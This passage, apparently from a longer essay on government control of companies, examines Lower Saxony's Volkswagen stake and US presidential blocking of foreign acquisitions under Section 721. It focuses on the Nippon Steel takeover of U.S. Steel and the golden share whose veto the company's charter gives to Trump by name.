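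The claim that VW needs the state as a long-term owner is weaker. Lower Saxony has kept its shares for more than 60 years, but the Porsche and Piëch families also show no sign of selling. The state adds a concern for jobs in one region. That can be a public benefit in a town like Emden, where laid-off workers would struggle to find similar work, but it doesn't help workers in Zwickau, who can't vote in Lower Saxony.

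### The premier's speech

The company can also influence the state. In August 2017 the newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported that Weil had let VW see the draft of a speech he gave to the state parliament in October 2015, a few weeks after US regulators revealed that the company had cheated on diesel emissions tests. The paper quoted an unnamed VW employee who said the company had rewritten the speech and toned it down.

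Weil denied this. He said his office had asked VW to check facts and legal points because a careless remark could have harmed the company in the American proceedings. He also said his criticism of VW had stayed in the speech. His opponents had good reason to exploit the story, since his coalition had lost its majority two days earlier and an election was coming.

Even on Weil's account, a company accused of fraud commented on what one of its overseers was about to tell parliament. This is a mild case of regulatory capture, and Weil's seat on the supervisory board made it more likely. German law required him to act in VW's interest as a board member, but as premier he also owed parliament a frank account. The reason he gave for sharing the draft was one a board member would give. He also depended on VW for many of the facts he was asking it to check.

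VW's closeness to the premier didn't stop state prosecutors in Braunschweig from fining the company €1 billion in June 2018 over the emissions scandal. The money went into Lower Saxony's budget, and as a shareholder the state bore about 12% of the cost.

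## How US presidents block acquisitions on security grounds

Unlike Lower Saxony at Volkswagen, a US president does not need shares to stop a foreign company from buying an American one. Congress created this power in 1988 through Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, largely out of concern about Japanese companies buying American defence suppliers. Presidents have used it to prohibit 11 transactions. The most disputed was Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which Joe Biden prohibited in January 2025 and Donald Trump approved five months later.

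### From notice to decision

CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, does most of the work. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other eight members are also senior officials of the president's own administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. **Notice.** The companies usually choose whether to notify CFIUS. If it clears the deal, the government generally can't reopen the case. If they stay silent, it can review the deal at any time, even years after completion.
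2. **Review.** CFIUS has 45 days to assess the risk, with help from a threat analysis by the Director of National Intelligence.
3. **Investigation.** If a threat remains, CFIUS has another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It also investigates most deals that would give a foreign government control.
4. **Mitigation.** CFIUS can negotiate or impose conditions that reduce the risk, such as limits on the buyer's access to data.
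5. **Referral.** If concerns remain, CFIUS can send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

These periods add up to 120 days, but companies often withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the clock.

Few cases reach the president. In 2025 CFIUS received 207 full notices and investigated 114 of them. It adopted mitigation measures for 25, while companies abandoned seven deals because they could not settle CFIUS's concerns or refused its terms. *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman 2014) explains that companies often give up when they learn that CFIUS will recommend a prohibition, because a public order would brand them a security threat. In the 1980s Nippon Steel dropped its purchase of a specialist metals business after Pentagon officials raised concerns and before Ronald Reagan had made a decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden's power grab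 hands Trump a steel company*. The list of presidential orders therefore leaves out many deals that Section 721 has stopped.

### What the president must find

The president must make two findings before prohibiting a deal. The first is that credible evidence leads the president to believe that the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". The second is that no other law, apart from a statute on economic emergencies, gives the president adequate means to deal with the risk. Both leave plenty of discretion, because the buyer need not have done anything wrong and the president judges whether other laws are adequate.

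Section 721 barely defines "national security". The text in the U.S. Code (2018) specifies only that the term covers homeland security, including critical infrastructure. It also lists factors for the president to consider, among them defence production, critical technologies and the buyer's links to a foreign government. The last factor listed is any other that the president or CFIUS considers appropriate.

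Officials are not allowed to publish what companies file with CFIUS, although they can share it with courts, Congress and allied governments. The president must announce a decision but doesn't have to publish the evidence for it. Congressional leaders and the heads of the relevant committees can ask for a briefing once the case is over.

Courts may not review the president's decision to prohibit a deal or either of the two findings. In the EU, by contrast, the European Court of Justice examined Hungary's reason for blocking the Xella purchase and rejected it as too weak. Scholars cited by Takiguchi (2026) argue that American courts tend to give presidents more room than agencies even where no law explicitly bars review. A company therefore faces the decision-maker whom courts can review least at the last step, when the stakes are highest.

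### What Ralls won in court

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), three of the sites lay within seven miles of the US Navy's restricted airspace and bombing zone, and the fourth was inside the airspace. Ralls notified CFIUS in June, after completing the purchase. CFIUS told it to stop building, and Barack Obama then ordered it to sell the companies, both without giving Ralls access to the evidence.

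Ralls sued, and a lower court dismissed its case. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). The judges held that Section 721's ban on judicial review did not stop companies from bringing constitutional claims about the procedure, because Congress had not clearly said that it did. The US Constitution bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law, and Ralls already owned the wind farm companies when Obama acted. He therefore had to give Ralls three things before deciding:

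- notice of the action he was considering
- access to the unclassified evidence behind it
- a chance to rebut that evidence

The government could keep classified evidence secret, and the judges left open whether it could also withhold internal advice by claiming executive privilege. The judges also could not question Obama's conclusion that the wind farms were a threat. The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026) points out that the government can cure a *Ralls* violation by repeating the procedure. Ralls could have refuted every unclassified document and still lost its wind farms, but this was never tested because the company settled with the government in 2015.

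The ruling also depended on Ralls having completed its purchase. A company whose deal is still pending does not yet own the target, so its due process claim may be harder to win.

A second case shows how little CFIUS may have to disclose. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought the American display-equipment maker Jupiter Systems in 2020 without telling CFIUS. In July 2025 Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter, and in February 2026 the Justice Department sued it for not doing so. This was the department's first lawsuit to enforce a Section 721 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Suirui complained that CFIUS had given it only a summary of the evidence. In May 2026 a district court agreed that Suirui could raise this defence but found that CFIUS had told it enough in its letters, and put Jupiter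 under a receiver while the case continued.

The Ralls ruling makes it harder for a president to act without evidence. But a president who wanted to block a deal for electoral reasons could give the company the unclassified evidence, wait for its reply and still sign the order.

### The eleven orders

| Year | President | Buyer and target | Business | Stage of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | George H. W. Bush | CATIC, MAMCO | Aerospace | Completed |
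| 2012 | Obama | Ralls, four wind farm companies | Renewable energy | Completed |
| 2016 | Obama | Grand Chip, Aixtron | Semiconductors | Proposed |
| 2017 | Trump | Canyon Bridge, Lattice | Semiconductors | Proposed |
| 2018 | Trump | Broadcom, Qualcomm | Semiconductors | Proposed |
| 2020 | Trump | Shiji, StayNTouch | Hotel software | Completed |
| 2020 | Trump | ByteDance, Musical.ly (later part of TikTok) | Social media | Completed; order not enforced |
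| 2024 | Biden | MineOne, land in Wyoming | Cryptocurrency mining | Completed |
| 2025 | Biden | Nippon Steel, U.S. Steel | Steel | Proposed; order not enforced |
| 2025 | Trump | Suirui, Jupiter Systems | Display equipment | Completed |
| 2026 | Trump | HieFo, Emcore's chip business | Semiconductors | Completed |

Where a deal was already complete, the president ordered the buyer to sell. Nine of the 11 buyers had Chinese owners or backers, and the security case is often easy to see. Willkie's *CFIUS Update* (2024) notes that MineOne's land was within a mile of a strategic missile base. Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) describes the HieFo order, which gave a company controlled by a Chinese citizen 180 days to give up its American chip assets. The Jupiter case also suggests continuity between rival administrations, since CFIUS asked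 Suirui to file a notice under Biden and Trump signed the order.

The two buyers without Chinese owners, Broadcom and Nippon Steel, both faced orders that observers suspected of serving other ends. So did ByteDance.

### Broadcom and TikTok

Broadcom, then based in Singapore, made a hostile bid of about $117 billion for the American chipmaker Qualcomm. Qualcomm's managers took the bid to CFIUS themselves. In March 2018 CFIUS made Qualcomm postpone a shareholders' meeting at which Broadcom hoped to win a majority of the board, and Trump blocked the takeover about a week later. The Treasury feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and let the Chinese company Huawei take the lead in 5G mobile networks.

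That was a plausible security concern, but the order also protected Qualcomm's managers from their shareholders, much as Portugal's veto protected PT's managers. Broadcom accused Qualcomm's managers of using CFIUS to keep their jobs. There is less reason to suspect that Trump acted on a personal grudge, since he had welcomed Broadcom's chief executive to the White House four months earlier to celebrate the company's plan to move its legal home to the United States. The case looks more like possible regulatory capture than political capture, because a company under threat supplied officials with a security argument that suited its managers.

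Political motives are easier to suspect in the TikTok case. In August 2020, during his re-election campaign, Trump ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American assets it had gained by buying Musical.ly. TikTok users had recently boasted of reserving seats at one of his rallies with no intention of attending. Trump also said the Treasury should receive a large share of the sale price, a demand with no obvious connection to protecting users' data. TikTok sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers and was taking property without compensation.

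However, concern about TikTok extended beyond Trump. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law, with support from both parties, that required ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. By then Trump had come to oppose a ban. He credited the app with helping him among young voters, and after returning to office he repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

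Trump's two positions on TikTok each matched his electoral interests at the time. But the 2026 deal also moved control away from ByteDance, which had always been the security aim. His changing treatment of the app is better evidence of what pressure a president can apply, and when, than of whether the risk was real.

### Nippon Steel in an election year

Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy U.S. Steel for $55 a share, about 40% above the market price. Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival, had offered $35 that August. The Nippon Steel deal was worth $14.9 billion, and U.S. Steel's shareholders approved it overwhelmingly in April 2024.

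The United Steelworkers union objected to the deal immediately because it wanted the company to stay American-owned. U.S. Steel is based in Pennsylvania, a swing state in the 2024 election. Trump promised to block the deal. Biden came out against it in March 2024, the month CFIUS received the companies' notice, and Kamala Harris also opposed it after replacing him as the Democratic candidate. All three had taken a position before CFIUS finished its review. In September the companies refiled their notice, which moved the decision past the November election.

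In a letter that December, CFIUS said it feared that Nippon Steel, as a global company, might one day reduce steelmaking in the United States to suit its operations elsewhere (Joseloff, 2025, *Following de novo CFIUS review, U.S. government approves Nippon Steel's proposed acquisition*). According to the Harvard Law Review, the committee agreed that the deal threatened national security but disagreed about what to do. It sent the case to Biden, which *Biden Blocks the Proposed Sale of U.S. Steel to Japanese-Based Nippon Steel* (Thompson Hine, 2025) describes as one possible outcome of a review.

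Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on 3 January 2025. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), repeats the two findings that Section 721 requires almost word for word and describes no specific threat. In an accompanying statement, he argued that national security required a strong steel industry under domestic ownership. The Washington Examiner calls this the first use of Section 721 against a buyer with no Chinese connection. It also traces the reasoning to Biden's 2022 order telling CFIUS to give more weight to supply chains and technological leadership.

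U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, called Biden's decision "shameful and corrupt", and the two companies went to court three days after the order. Their *Petition for Review* (2025) accused Biden and CFIUS of corrupting the procedure "to serve the President's personal political agenda". They claimed that Biden had decided before any investigation, making CFIUS's review a sham and their chance to answer the evidence worthless.

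To get around the ban on judicial review, Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel argued that Biden had denied them a fair hearing, which did not require showing that he was wrong about steel. His early public opposition was useful evidence, although a president can announce a view and still change it after reading a report. The claim would also have tested whether Ralls v. CFIUS protected companies whose deal was still pending. The court never had to decide, because President Trump reopened the security review first.

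### Trump's reversal

Japan's prime minister publicly lobbied Trump to change his mind, and Republican members of Congress did so privately. Nippon Steel had also hired Ballard Partners in April 2024, and the firm lobbied the White House in early 2025. One of its founders, Brian Ballard, was a leading fundraiser for Trump. Hiring the firm gave Nippon Steel access, but that doesn't show that the access changed the decision.

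On 7 April 2025 Trump told CFIUS to restart its review of the deal from the beginning and to advise him whether the companies' proposals would address the risk. He cited as his authority a standard clause in Biden's order that reserved the power to issue further orders. Weil says that no president had previously reopened a case that another had closed. CFIUS reported on 21 May, and on 13 June Trump approved the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement.

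The innocent explanation for the two decisions is that the terms had improved. Trump repeated Biden's finding of a threat but concluded that the new agreement would reduce the risk enough. Nippon Steel had originally offered to invest $2.7 billion in U.S. Steel's ageing plants, and it now promised about $11 billion by 2028. It also agreed to maintain American production capacity and gave the US government a golden share. CFIUS's main objection had been that capacity might be cut in future, and the commitment to maintain it addressed this directly.

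This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because Biden had also received improved offers. The Harvard Law Review cites a Reuters report from December 2024 that the deal was heading for prohibition despite revised proposals, and shortly afterwards Nippon Steel reportedly offered the government a ten-year veto over capacity cuts. Joseloff adds that CFIUS routinely uses agreements to address concerns about domestic production, for example by requiring a company to consult the government before it closes a plant. Biden therefore had a familiar alternative to prohibition. He may have doubted that any promise would bind a foreign owner for decades, or he may have been unwilling to disappoint the union.

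The timing doesn't settle the question either. Biden signed his order two months after the election, when he had no more campaigns to fight, which counts against the idea that he was simply seeking votes. He might still have wanted to keep a promise to an ally. Trump opposed the deal while he needed Pennsylvania's votes and approved it after he won them. This fits electoral calculation rather well, but he also had much more power to improve the terms as president than as a candidate.

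The two presidents may have disagreed about the same risk in good faith. Their disagreement still shows how little Section 721 constrains a president's decision, since the same threat finding supported both a prohibition and an approval. Before CFIUS had investigated the purchase, both men promised to stop it. Those promises are better evidence of political motive, because neither man could yet know what the committee would find or what Nippon Steel would offer.

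Those early promises also improved the government's bargaining position. Nippon Steel knew that Trump could leave Biden's prohibition in place and that no court could review the finding behind it. The Washington Examiner argues that this leverage produced the concessions. Trump consented on extensive conditions, and some of them, such as keeping U.S. Steel's name, are hard to connect with military steel supplies. Weil warns that Trump's order contains the same reservation clause as Biden's, so a later president could try to reopen the deal.

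### Blocking once and keeping a veto

A prohibition is a severe use of state power, but it gives the president no continuing role in running the target. If Biden's order had stood, U.S. Steel would have kept its existing shareholders and could have closed plants without the president's approval. A president would have had to wait for another foreign buyer before using Section 721 again.

A mitigation agreement lasts longer. CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025. The company can read its obligations in advance, and CFIUS normally enforces them after a breach, by fining the company or seeking other remedies. Some agreements also give the government a veto over particular decisions. Joseloff argues that the golden share would be a significant departure because it makes the government an active shareholder with a say over a wide range of business decisions, including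 ones not directly related to steel capacity or supply chains.

A foreign buyer chooses when to bid, and a president can block the bid only once. Under a permanent veto, a company may have to ask for consent in any year, including an election year, and the government can demand something in return each time. Biden's prohibition of the U.S. Steel sale would have given him no power over the company's plant in Granite City, where Trump intervened three months after approving the sale.

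## U.S. Steel: a veto held by the president in person

Nippon Steel completed its purchase of U.S. Steel on 18 June 2025, five days after Donald Trump approved it. As a condition of approval, the US government received its first golden share in any company. U.S. Steel's charter gives the share's veto to Trump by name for as long as he is president. Within three months, his administration had kept an Illinois plant running by threatening to use the veto.

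### What needs consent

The golden share is a single share of "Class G" preferred stock, according to S&P Global. Nippon Steel's *[Update to Disclosed Matters] Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) states that the share pays no dividend, can't be transferred by the government, and carries no vote except to appoint and remove one director. Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary shares. But at a White House event on 12 June, Trump said that the golden share "gives you total control" and likened it to 51% ownership, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Government Will Get ‘Golden Share’ in US Steel* (2025).

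The government's power comes from a list of decisions that U.S. Steel can't make without written consent. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the list from the charter.

| Decision that needs consent | When the requirement ends |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | No date |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home abroad | No date |
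| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investments | No date |
| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works | 18 June 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
| Not following government recommendations on trade actions | No date |
| Making a material purchase of an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | No date |
| Charging average spot prices below 85% of a market benchmark over six months | No date |
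| Accepting direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No date |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Making material changes to American sourcing of steel and raw materials, unless meant to benefit the company or its customers | No date |

Some of these items have a plausible link to national security, but others mainly protect particular groups. For example, if the benchmark price averages $900 a ton over six months, U.S. Steel needs consent to average less than $765. This requirement protects rival American steelmakers from a price war with a rich foreign owner, at the expense of steel customers. The government could reply that a price war might close other American mills, but the same argument would justify a price floor in almost any industry.

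The trade item works more like an order than a veto, because U.S. Steel must follow recommendations from the Treasury and Commerce departments unless Trump lets it disregard them. The investment item is similar. Nippon Steel needs permission to reduce or delay the $11 billion investment it promised.

The charter doesn't contain all the terms. Nippon Steel's summary also lists moving production or jobs out of the United States, which the charter doesn't list separately and which may come from the unpublished security agreement. In August 2025 members of Congress from steel-producing districts wrote to Trump asking for more information and complaining of "a lack of clarity" about how the golden share would work in practice (Office of Representative Mrvan, 2025).

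### The clause that names Trump

Under the charter, consent must come from "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. When reporters asked why, the White House replied that the power belonged to "whoever the president is", according to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The charter doesn't support that answer, because the next president will have no direct right to give or refuse consent.

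A later president could still get much the same result. Presidents choose the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and can dismiss them, so a president who wanted a plant to stay open could usually get both departments to refuse consent to its closure. But two departments, each with its own lawyers and records, would have to agree, and a secretary who objected could resign in public. U.S. Steel would probably also find it easier to challenge the departments' refusal in court than a refusal by Trump.

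The consent clause sets no deadline or criteria for a decision and doesn't require Trump to give reasons. Any action that needs consent is void from the start without it, so Trump can block a plan by not replying. Under the Belgian scheme, the company could go ahead if the government didn't reply. U.S. Steel can at least tell which decisions need consent.

### The Commerce Department takes over

On 20 November 2025 Trump wrote to the company, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock". In the same letter he delegated his consent rights to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, as the government's director. Both men keep these roles while they work for the government unless Trump decides otherwise, so he can take back any decision he wants to make himself.

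The letter refers to the sixth version of U.S. Steel's charter. The list that Techdirt reprints comes from the fifth, which The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies as the version filed when the deal closed. The revision appears to have kept the main powers. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U. S. Steel Golden Share* (2025), from a steel industry association, lists changing the company's name, moving its headquarters and closing plants among the decisions Kimmitt can veto.

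Delegation should make decisions more routine, since Kimmitt has staff who know the steel trade. But it also gives one department several conflicting roles. Commerce helps to monitor the security agreement, one of its officials decides on vetoes, and one of its lawyers sits on the board. Kimmitt's part of the department also investigates foreign steelmakers accused of selling in America at unfairly low prices, and U.S. Steel benefits when the department imposes duties on them. An official who is accountable for U.S. Steel's plants has an extra reason to side with the company in those cases. Even if Kimmitt is scrupulous, this could lead to regulatory capture.

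The board seat gives the government much better information about U.S. Steel than Britain's Business Secretary has about Royal Mail. Nippon Steel appoints up to eight of the company's nine directors, but three independent directors form a Government Security Committee that reports to the government and must approve any cut in American production capacity. Two of the three are Nippon Steel appointees whom CFIUS did not object to, so Shapiro is presumably the third. He should now hear about a planned closure before the workers do. That may prevent a bad decision, but it also means the government could block the next closure without anyone outside the company knowing.

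### Granite City

U.S. Steel idled one of the two blast furnaces at Granite City Works, near St Louis, in 2019 and the other in 2023, which left the plant processing steel slabs made elsewhere. In early September 2025 the company told the plant's roughly 800 workers that it would stop processing slabs there in November. It planned to concentrate the work at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana, and said that nobody at Granite City would lose their job or take a pay cut.

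Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then phoned U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt. Paoli, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that Lutnick said he would not allow the plant to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. Lutnick also told CNBC that paying people at a plant that wasn't operating was "nonsense". On 19 September U.S. Steel announced it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City "indefinitely".

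Three days later, the White House confirmed that it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). U.S. Steel declined to discuss its conversations with the administration.

By its own account, the White House only threatened to use the veto, and the company had promised to keep paying the workers. Some later accounts make the episode sound more formal and more drastic than it was. *Tools of Statecraft*, the Harvard Law Review's comment on the deal, describes it as an exercise of the veto that saved 800 people from being out of work. The workers did have good reason to worry, because a company is unlikely to pay them indefinitely to do nothing.

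Lutnick's phone call got the result without a written refusal, so nobody had to decide whether U.S. Steel's plan broke the rules. The charter exempts "temporary idling", and the company maintained that it was complying fully with the agreement. The steelworkers' union accused it of trying to "wiggle out" of Nippon Steel's promises. A written refusal might have led to an argument, possibly in court, about what counts as temporary.

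Trump's motives are also open to argument. The intervention fits Shleifer and Vishny's model in one respect, since it protected visible jobs without spending public money. Any loss fell on Nippon Steel, whose Japanese shareholders can't vote in American elections, which makes a foreign-owned company an even more convenient target than a domestic one. U.S. Steel lost the savings from doing the work at fewer plants, but this extra cost may have been modest because the company was going to pay the wages anyway.

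Electoral motives don't explain the decision so well. Trump lost Illinois in all three of his presidential campaigns, and U.S. Steel wanted to concentrate work partly in Pennsylvania, the swing state that had mattered so much to the deal. A president thinking only about swing states would have let the plan go ahead. Trump may have been thinking of steelworkers across the country, or of the embarrassment if a plant stopped three months after he had promised that the deal would protect American steel. Another, respectable explanation is that the government was holding Nippon Steel to the restrictions it had just accepted on idling the plant.

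### The furnace restarts

In December 2025 U.S. Steel began restarting one of the two idle blast furnaces at Granite City. The company attributed the decision to customer demand and ordinary business planning (U. S. Steel, 2025). According to U. S. Steel (2026), the furnace was producing steel again by 30 March 2026, and the company had hired about 400 people to support it.

Manufacturing Dive describes the restart as a reversal that followed pushback from city and union officials. Both explanations could be partly right. The golden share gave nobody the power to order a restart, but it may have made restarting more attractive. Once U.S. Steel had to keep the rest of the plant running, it needed a steady supply of slabs, which it could make on site.

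If demand was the main reason, Lutnick's intervention looks better in hindsight, because U.S. Steel would otherwise have stopped processing at the plant a month before it wanted to expand there. But the company would have had good reason to cite customer demand even if it restarted the furnace to please the government. Burritt's December statement also mentioned a wish "to discuss support for Granite City Works" with the union and elected officials. He didn't say what kind of support he meant, but the phrase leaves room for the company to ask for something in return.

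The charter requires consent to close Granite City only until 18 June 2027, eight years before the protection ends for the other plants. After that, the jobs of the 400 new workers will depend mostly on the price of steel and on whether U.S. Steel wants the government's goodwill on the many subjects for which it will still need permission.

### The union talks of 2026

U.S. Steel's contract with the United Steelworkers expired at the end of August 2026, two months before congressional elections. The union's contract with Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival in which the government holds no golden share, expired at the same time. The union had opposed Nippon Steel's takeover and said it was "disappointed" with the final deal (Boak and Levy 2025, *Trump administration offers details of its ‘golden share’ in US Steel deal*).

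The charter gives Trump no say over pay rises, health insurance or strikes. It can still affect bargaining, because U.S. Steel had already promised the government things that a union normally has to fight for. In Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), republished from Bloomberg Law, Alvin Velazquez, a professor of labour law at Indiana University, argues that the golden share gives the union leverage over subjects that are "hard to bargain over". The union started with some protection against closures and offshoring, so it could concentrate on other demands.

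The same promises may also have made the company more cautious about pay. If orders fall, U.S. Steel can't close a plant or postpone an investment without the president's consent, so a generous wage deal is riskier for it than for a company that can cut costs elsewhere. The golden share also doesn't stop U.S. Steel from moving jobs to its non-union plants within the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover. Velazquez calls the share a "wild card" in the hands of a president who isn't consistently pro-union.

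On 23 July U.S. Steel offered an 18% wage increase in a five-year contract. The two sides didn't reach a deal and extended the old contract until 30 September. Raw Story's *‘What a phony!’ Trump said to be ensnared in steelworker trap* (2026) reported in mid-September that health care costs remained a major obstacle. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the golden share put Trump "in a bind".

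Trump had told the public that he had total control of U.S. Steel, so workers could reasonably ask why he didn't make it pay for their health care. He had to choose between siding with a union in a pay dispute, as a Republican president, and disappointing voters he had courted for years. A veto can therefore expose a politician to blame as well as help him win votes. The pressure to intervene may grow even when he would rather stay out.

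Both settlements came after the elections on 3 November. Cleveland-Cliffs settled first. Inside INdiana Business' *Cleveland-Cliffs, United Steelworkers reach agreement on labor contracts* (2026) reported that the deal raises base wages by more than 18%, includes protections on health insurance premiums and commits the company to upgrading its plants. On 19 November WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reported a deal covering more than 10,000 workers at 13 U.S. Steel sites. A tentative agreement takes effect only if the union's members approve it.

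These results could have occurred without the golden share. Cleveland-Cliffs, which has no golden share, agreed to a wage rise slightly above what U.S. Steel had offered in July. But the two companies' deals aren't independent, because the union bargains with both at once and uses each settlement to put pressure on the other. Susan Schurman, a labour professor at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that a settlement at U.S. Steel would leave Cleveland-Cliffs very exposed to a strike. The golden share could therefore have influenced both deals, even though Cleveland-Cliffs signed first.

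U.S. Steel's labor agreement with the United Steelworkers includes $4.5 billion of investment in union-represented plants, with "significant safety improvements", according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026). Some of this may overlap with the $11 billion that Nippon Steel had already promised the government. If so, the union would still have gained a guarantee that much of the money will go to plants where its members work.

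Steel investment was politically useful elsewhere that autumn. Quarshie (2026), in *Trump to announce $15 billion Iowa steel project*, reported on 28 September that Trump was about to announce a large investment in a state where Republicans were defending seats. The project would count as a use of the golden share only if U.S. Steel were the investor and had promised it in return for consent to something else. Neither is established, so the project is better evidence of the appeal of steel jobs in an election year than of how the veto is used.

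### The case for the golden share

*Tools of Statecraft* calls the golden share "a welcome new tool" for economic and national security. It first argues that the share is lawful. Courts can in principle review the terms of a security agreement, but those terms need only resolve whatever threat the government has identified. This is probably right, but it is a better reason to think the government would win in court than to think the arrangement is wise.

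Nippon Steel agreed to the terms, which weakens any complaint it might make about them. It could have walked away, and it paid $14.2 billion for U.S. Steel's shares knowing what the government wanted. CFIUS had also put many similar terms into earlier agreements, such as requirements to appoint American citizens to certain jobs. But Nippon Steel agreed while Biden's prohibition still stood, and it accepted a list of subjects for Trump to decide on when it could not know how he would decide. Steel customers, who may pay for the price floor, were not party to the agreement.

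Part of the defence is that a golden share is more flexible than most CFIUS agreements, which set fixed rules that may prove too strict or too lenient as the market changes. Under a golden share, U.S. Steel can explain why it wants to close a plant, and the government can say yes. *Tools of Statecraft* describes this as a continuing dialogue. It compares the government to a principal, such as an employer, and the company to an agent who must act in the principal's interest.

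Suppose U.S. Steel wants to replace an old mill in 2030 with a cleaner one 50 miles away. A fixed rule against closures would block the plan even if everyone, including the union, preferred the new mill. A sensible holder of the golden share could approve it in a week. But the holder could also demand that the company build the new mill in a different state, or ask it to praise the president at the opening ceremony. The law gives the company little protection against such requests, because a holder who is free to make sensible exceptions is also free to make self-interested ones.

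The comparison with a principal and agent assumes that the holder wants what is good for the country. *Tools of Statecraft* argues that the government uses its veto to make the company put the national interest before its own. That is true only if the veto serves the national interest, which is the point in dispute. Granite City also does little to support the case for dialogue, because the part that became public was a threat. The administration also told CFIUS, in its own investment policy, to stop using open-ended agreements, as Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*.

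*Tools of Statecraft* accepts that golden shares will rarely be the right answer. A veto may not be enough to make a very dangerous takeover safe, and when a takeover is nearly harmless, the prospect of a permanent government veto may drive away a useful investor. That leaves takeovers of moderate risk, and until Congress adds more safeguards, the executive branch will decide which ones those are.

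The golden share has some support on the left. The New Republic's *Donald Trump Is Doing Socialism Now* calls it "a promising new experiment in regulatory policy" but also warns of its dangers. People who want governments to have more say over large companies may therefore welcome the golden share even if they dislike the president who holds it.

### Objections to the share and to its holder

Some critics object to any such role for the government. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the administration's stakes in private companies "state corporatism" and cites the U.S. Steel share as an example. Brown makes a narrower economic argument in *Trump bossing around U.S. Steel could cost jobs down the line*, favouring government help to modernise old mills and Minnesota's iron mines but seeing no historical evidence that keeping old mills running to save jobs works in the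 long term. The Granite City furnace is an early test of that view, but a few months of production are not enough to judge it.

Others, including Heifetz, doubt that this takeover needed any conditions. The trade analyst Scott Lincicome, quoted by Techdirt, argues that the American military needs very little domestic steel and gets none of it from U.S. Steel. If they are right, the government should have approved the takeover without requiring a golden share. Defenders could answer that a country may need much more steel in a long war than in peacetime, which would justify protecting capacity but hardly the company's name.

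*Tools of Statecraft* lists several more objections and rejects them. Lincicome also fears misuse and abuse, the law professor Stephen Bainbridge fears that foreign investors will stay away, and the columnist Andy Kessler sees a step toward fascism. David Plotinsky, who used to run the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to take shares in companies it reviews.

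Techdirt's complaint is mainly about Trump. It argues that a normal security agreement would give control to agencies with expertise and continuity, whoever was president. It calls the charter a "personal capture of corporate governance". It also claims that Trump can veto executive pay, but the clause it reprints restricts only cuts to base salaries.

| Objection | Does it apply to any golden share? | What naming Trump adds |
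|---|---|---|
| Governments should not direct private companies | Yes | Nothing |
| Protecting old plants delays modernisation | Yes, if the veto covers closures | Nothing |
| The takeover posed no security threat | No, only to this deal | Nothing |
| A permanent veto deters foreign investors | Yes | More uncertainty, because one person's wishes are harder to predict |
| The holder may use the veto to win votes | Yes, if the holder depends on voters | Fewer people who could refuse to go along |
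| One politician controls company decisions personally | No | This is the whole objection |

Most of these objections would remain if the charter had never mentioned Trump. At Granite City the Commerce Secretary made the call, and he could have done the same if his department and the Treasury had held the veto. He would have needed the Treasury's agreement, but Trump had appointed both secretaries and could dismiss either. The clause naming Trump matters more when officials disagree with him. A Treasury Secretary who thought a refusal would frighten investors could withhold support if the two departments held the veto, but has no formal role while Trump holds it.

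The naming clause will stop having effect by 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. The two departments will then hold a veto with no criteria, no deadline and no duty to give reasons. For another six years, it will cover closures at every plant except Granite City.

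## China's one percent stakes in internet companies

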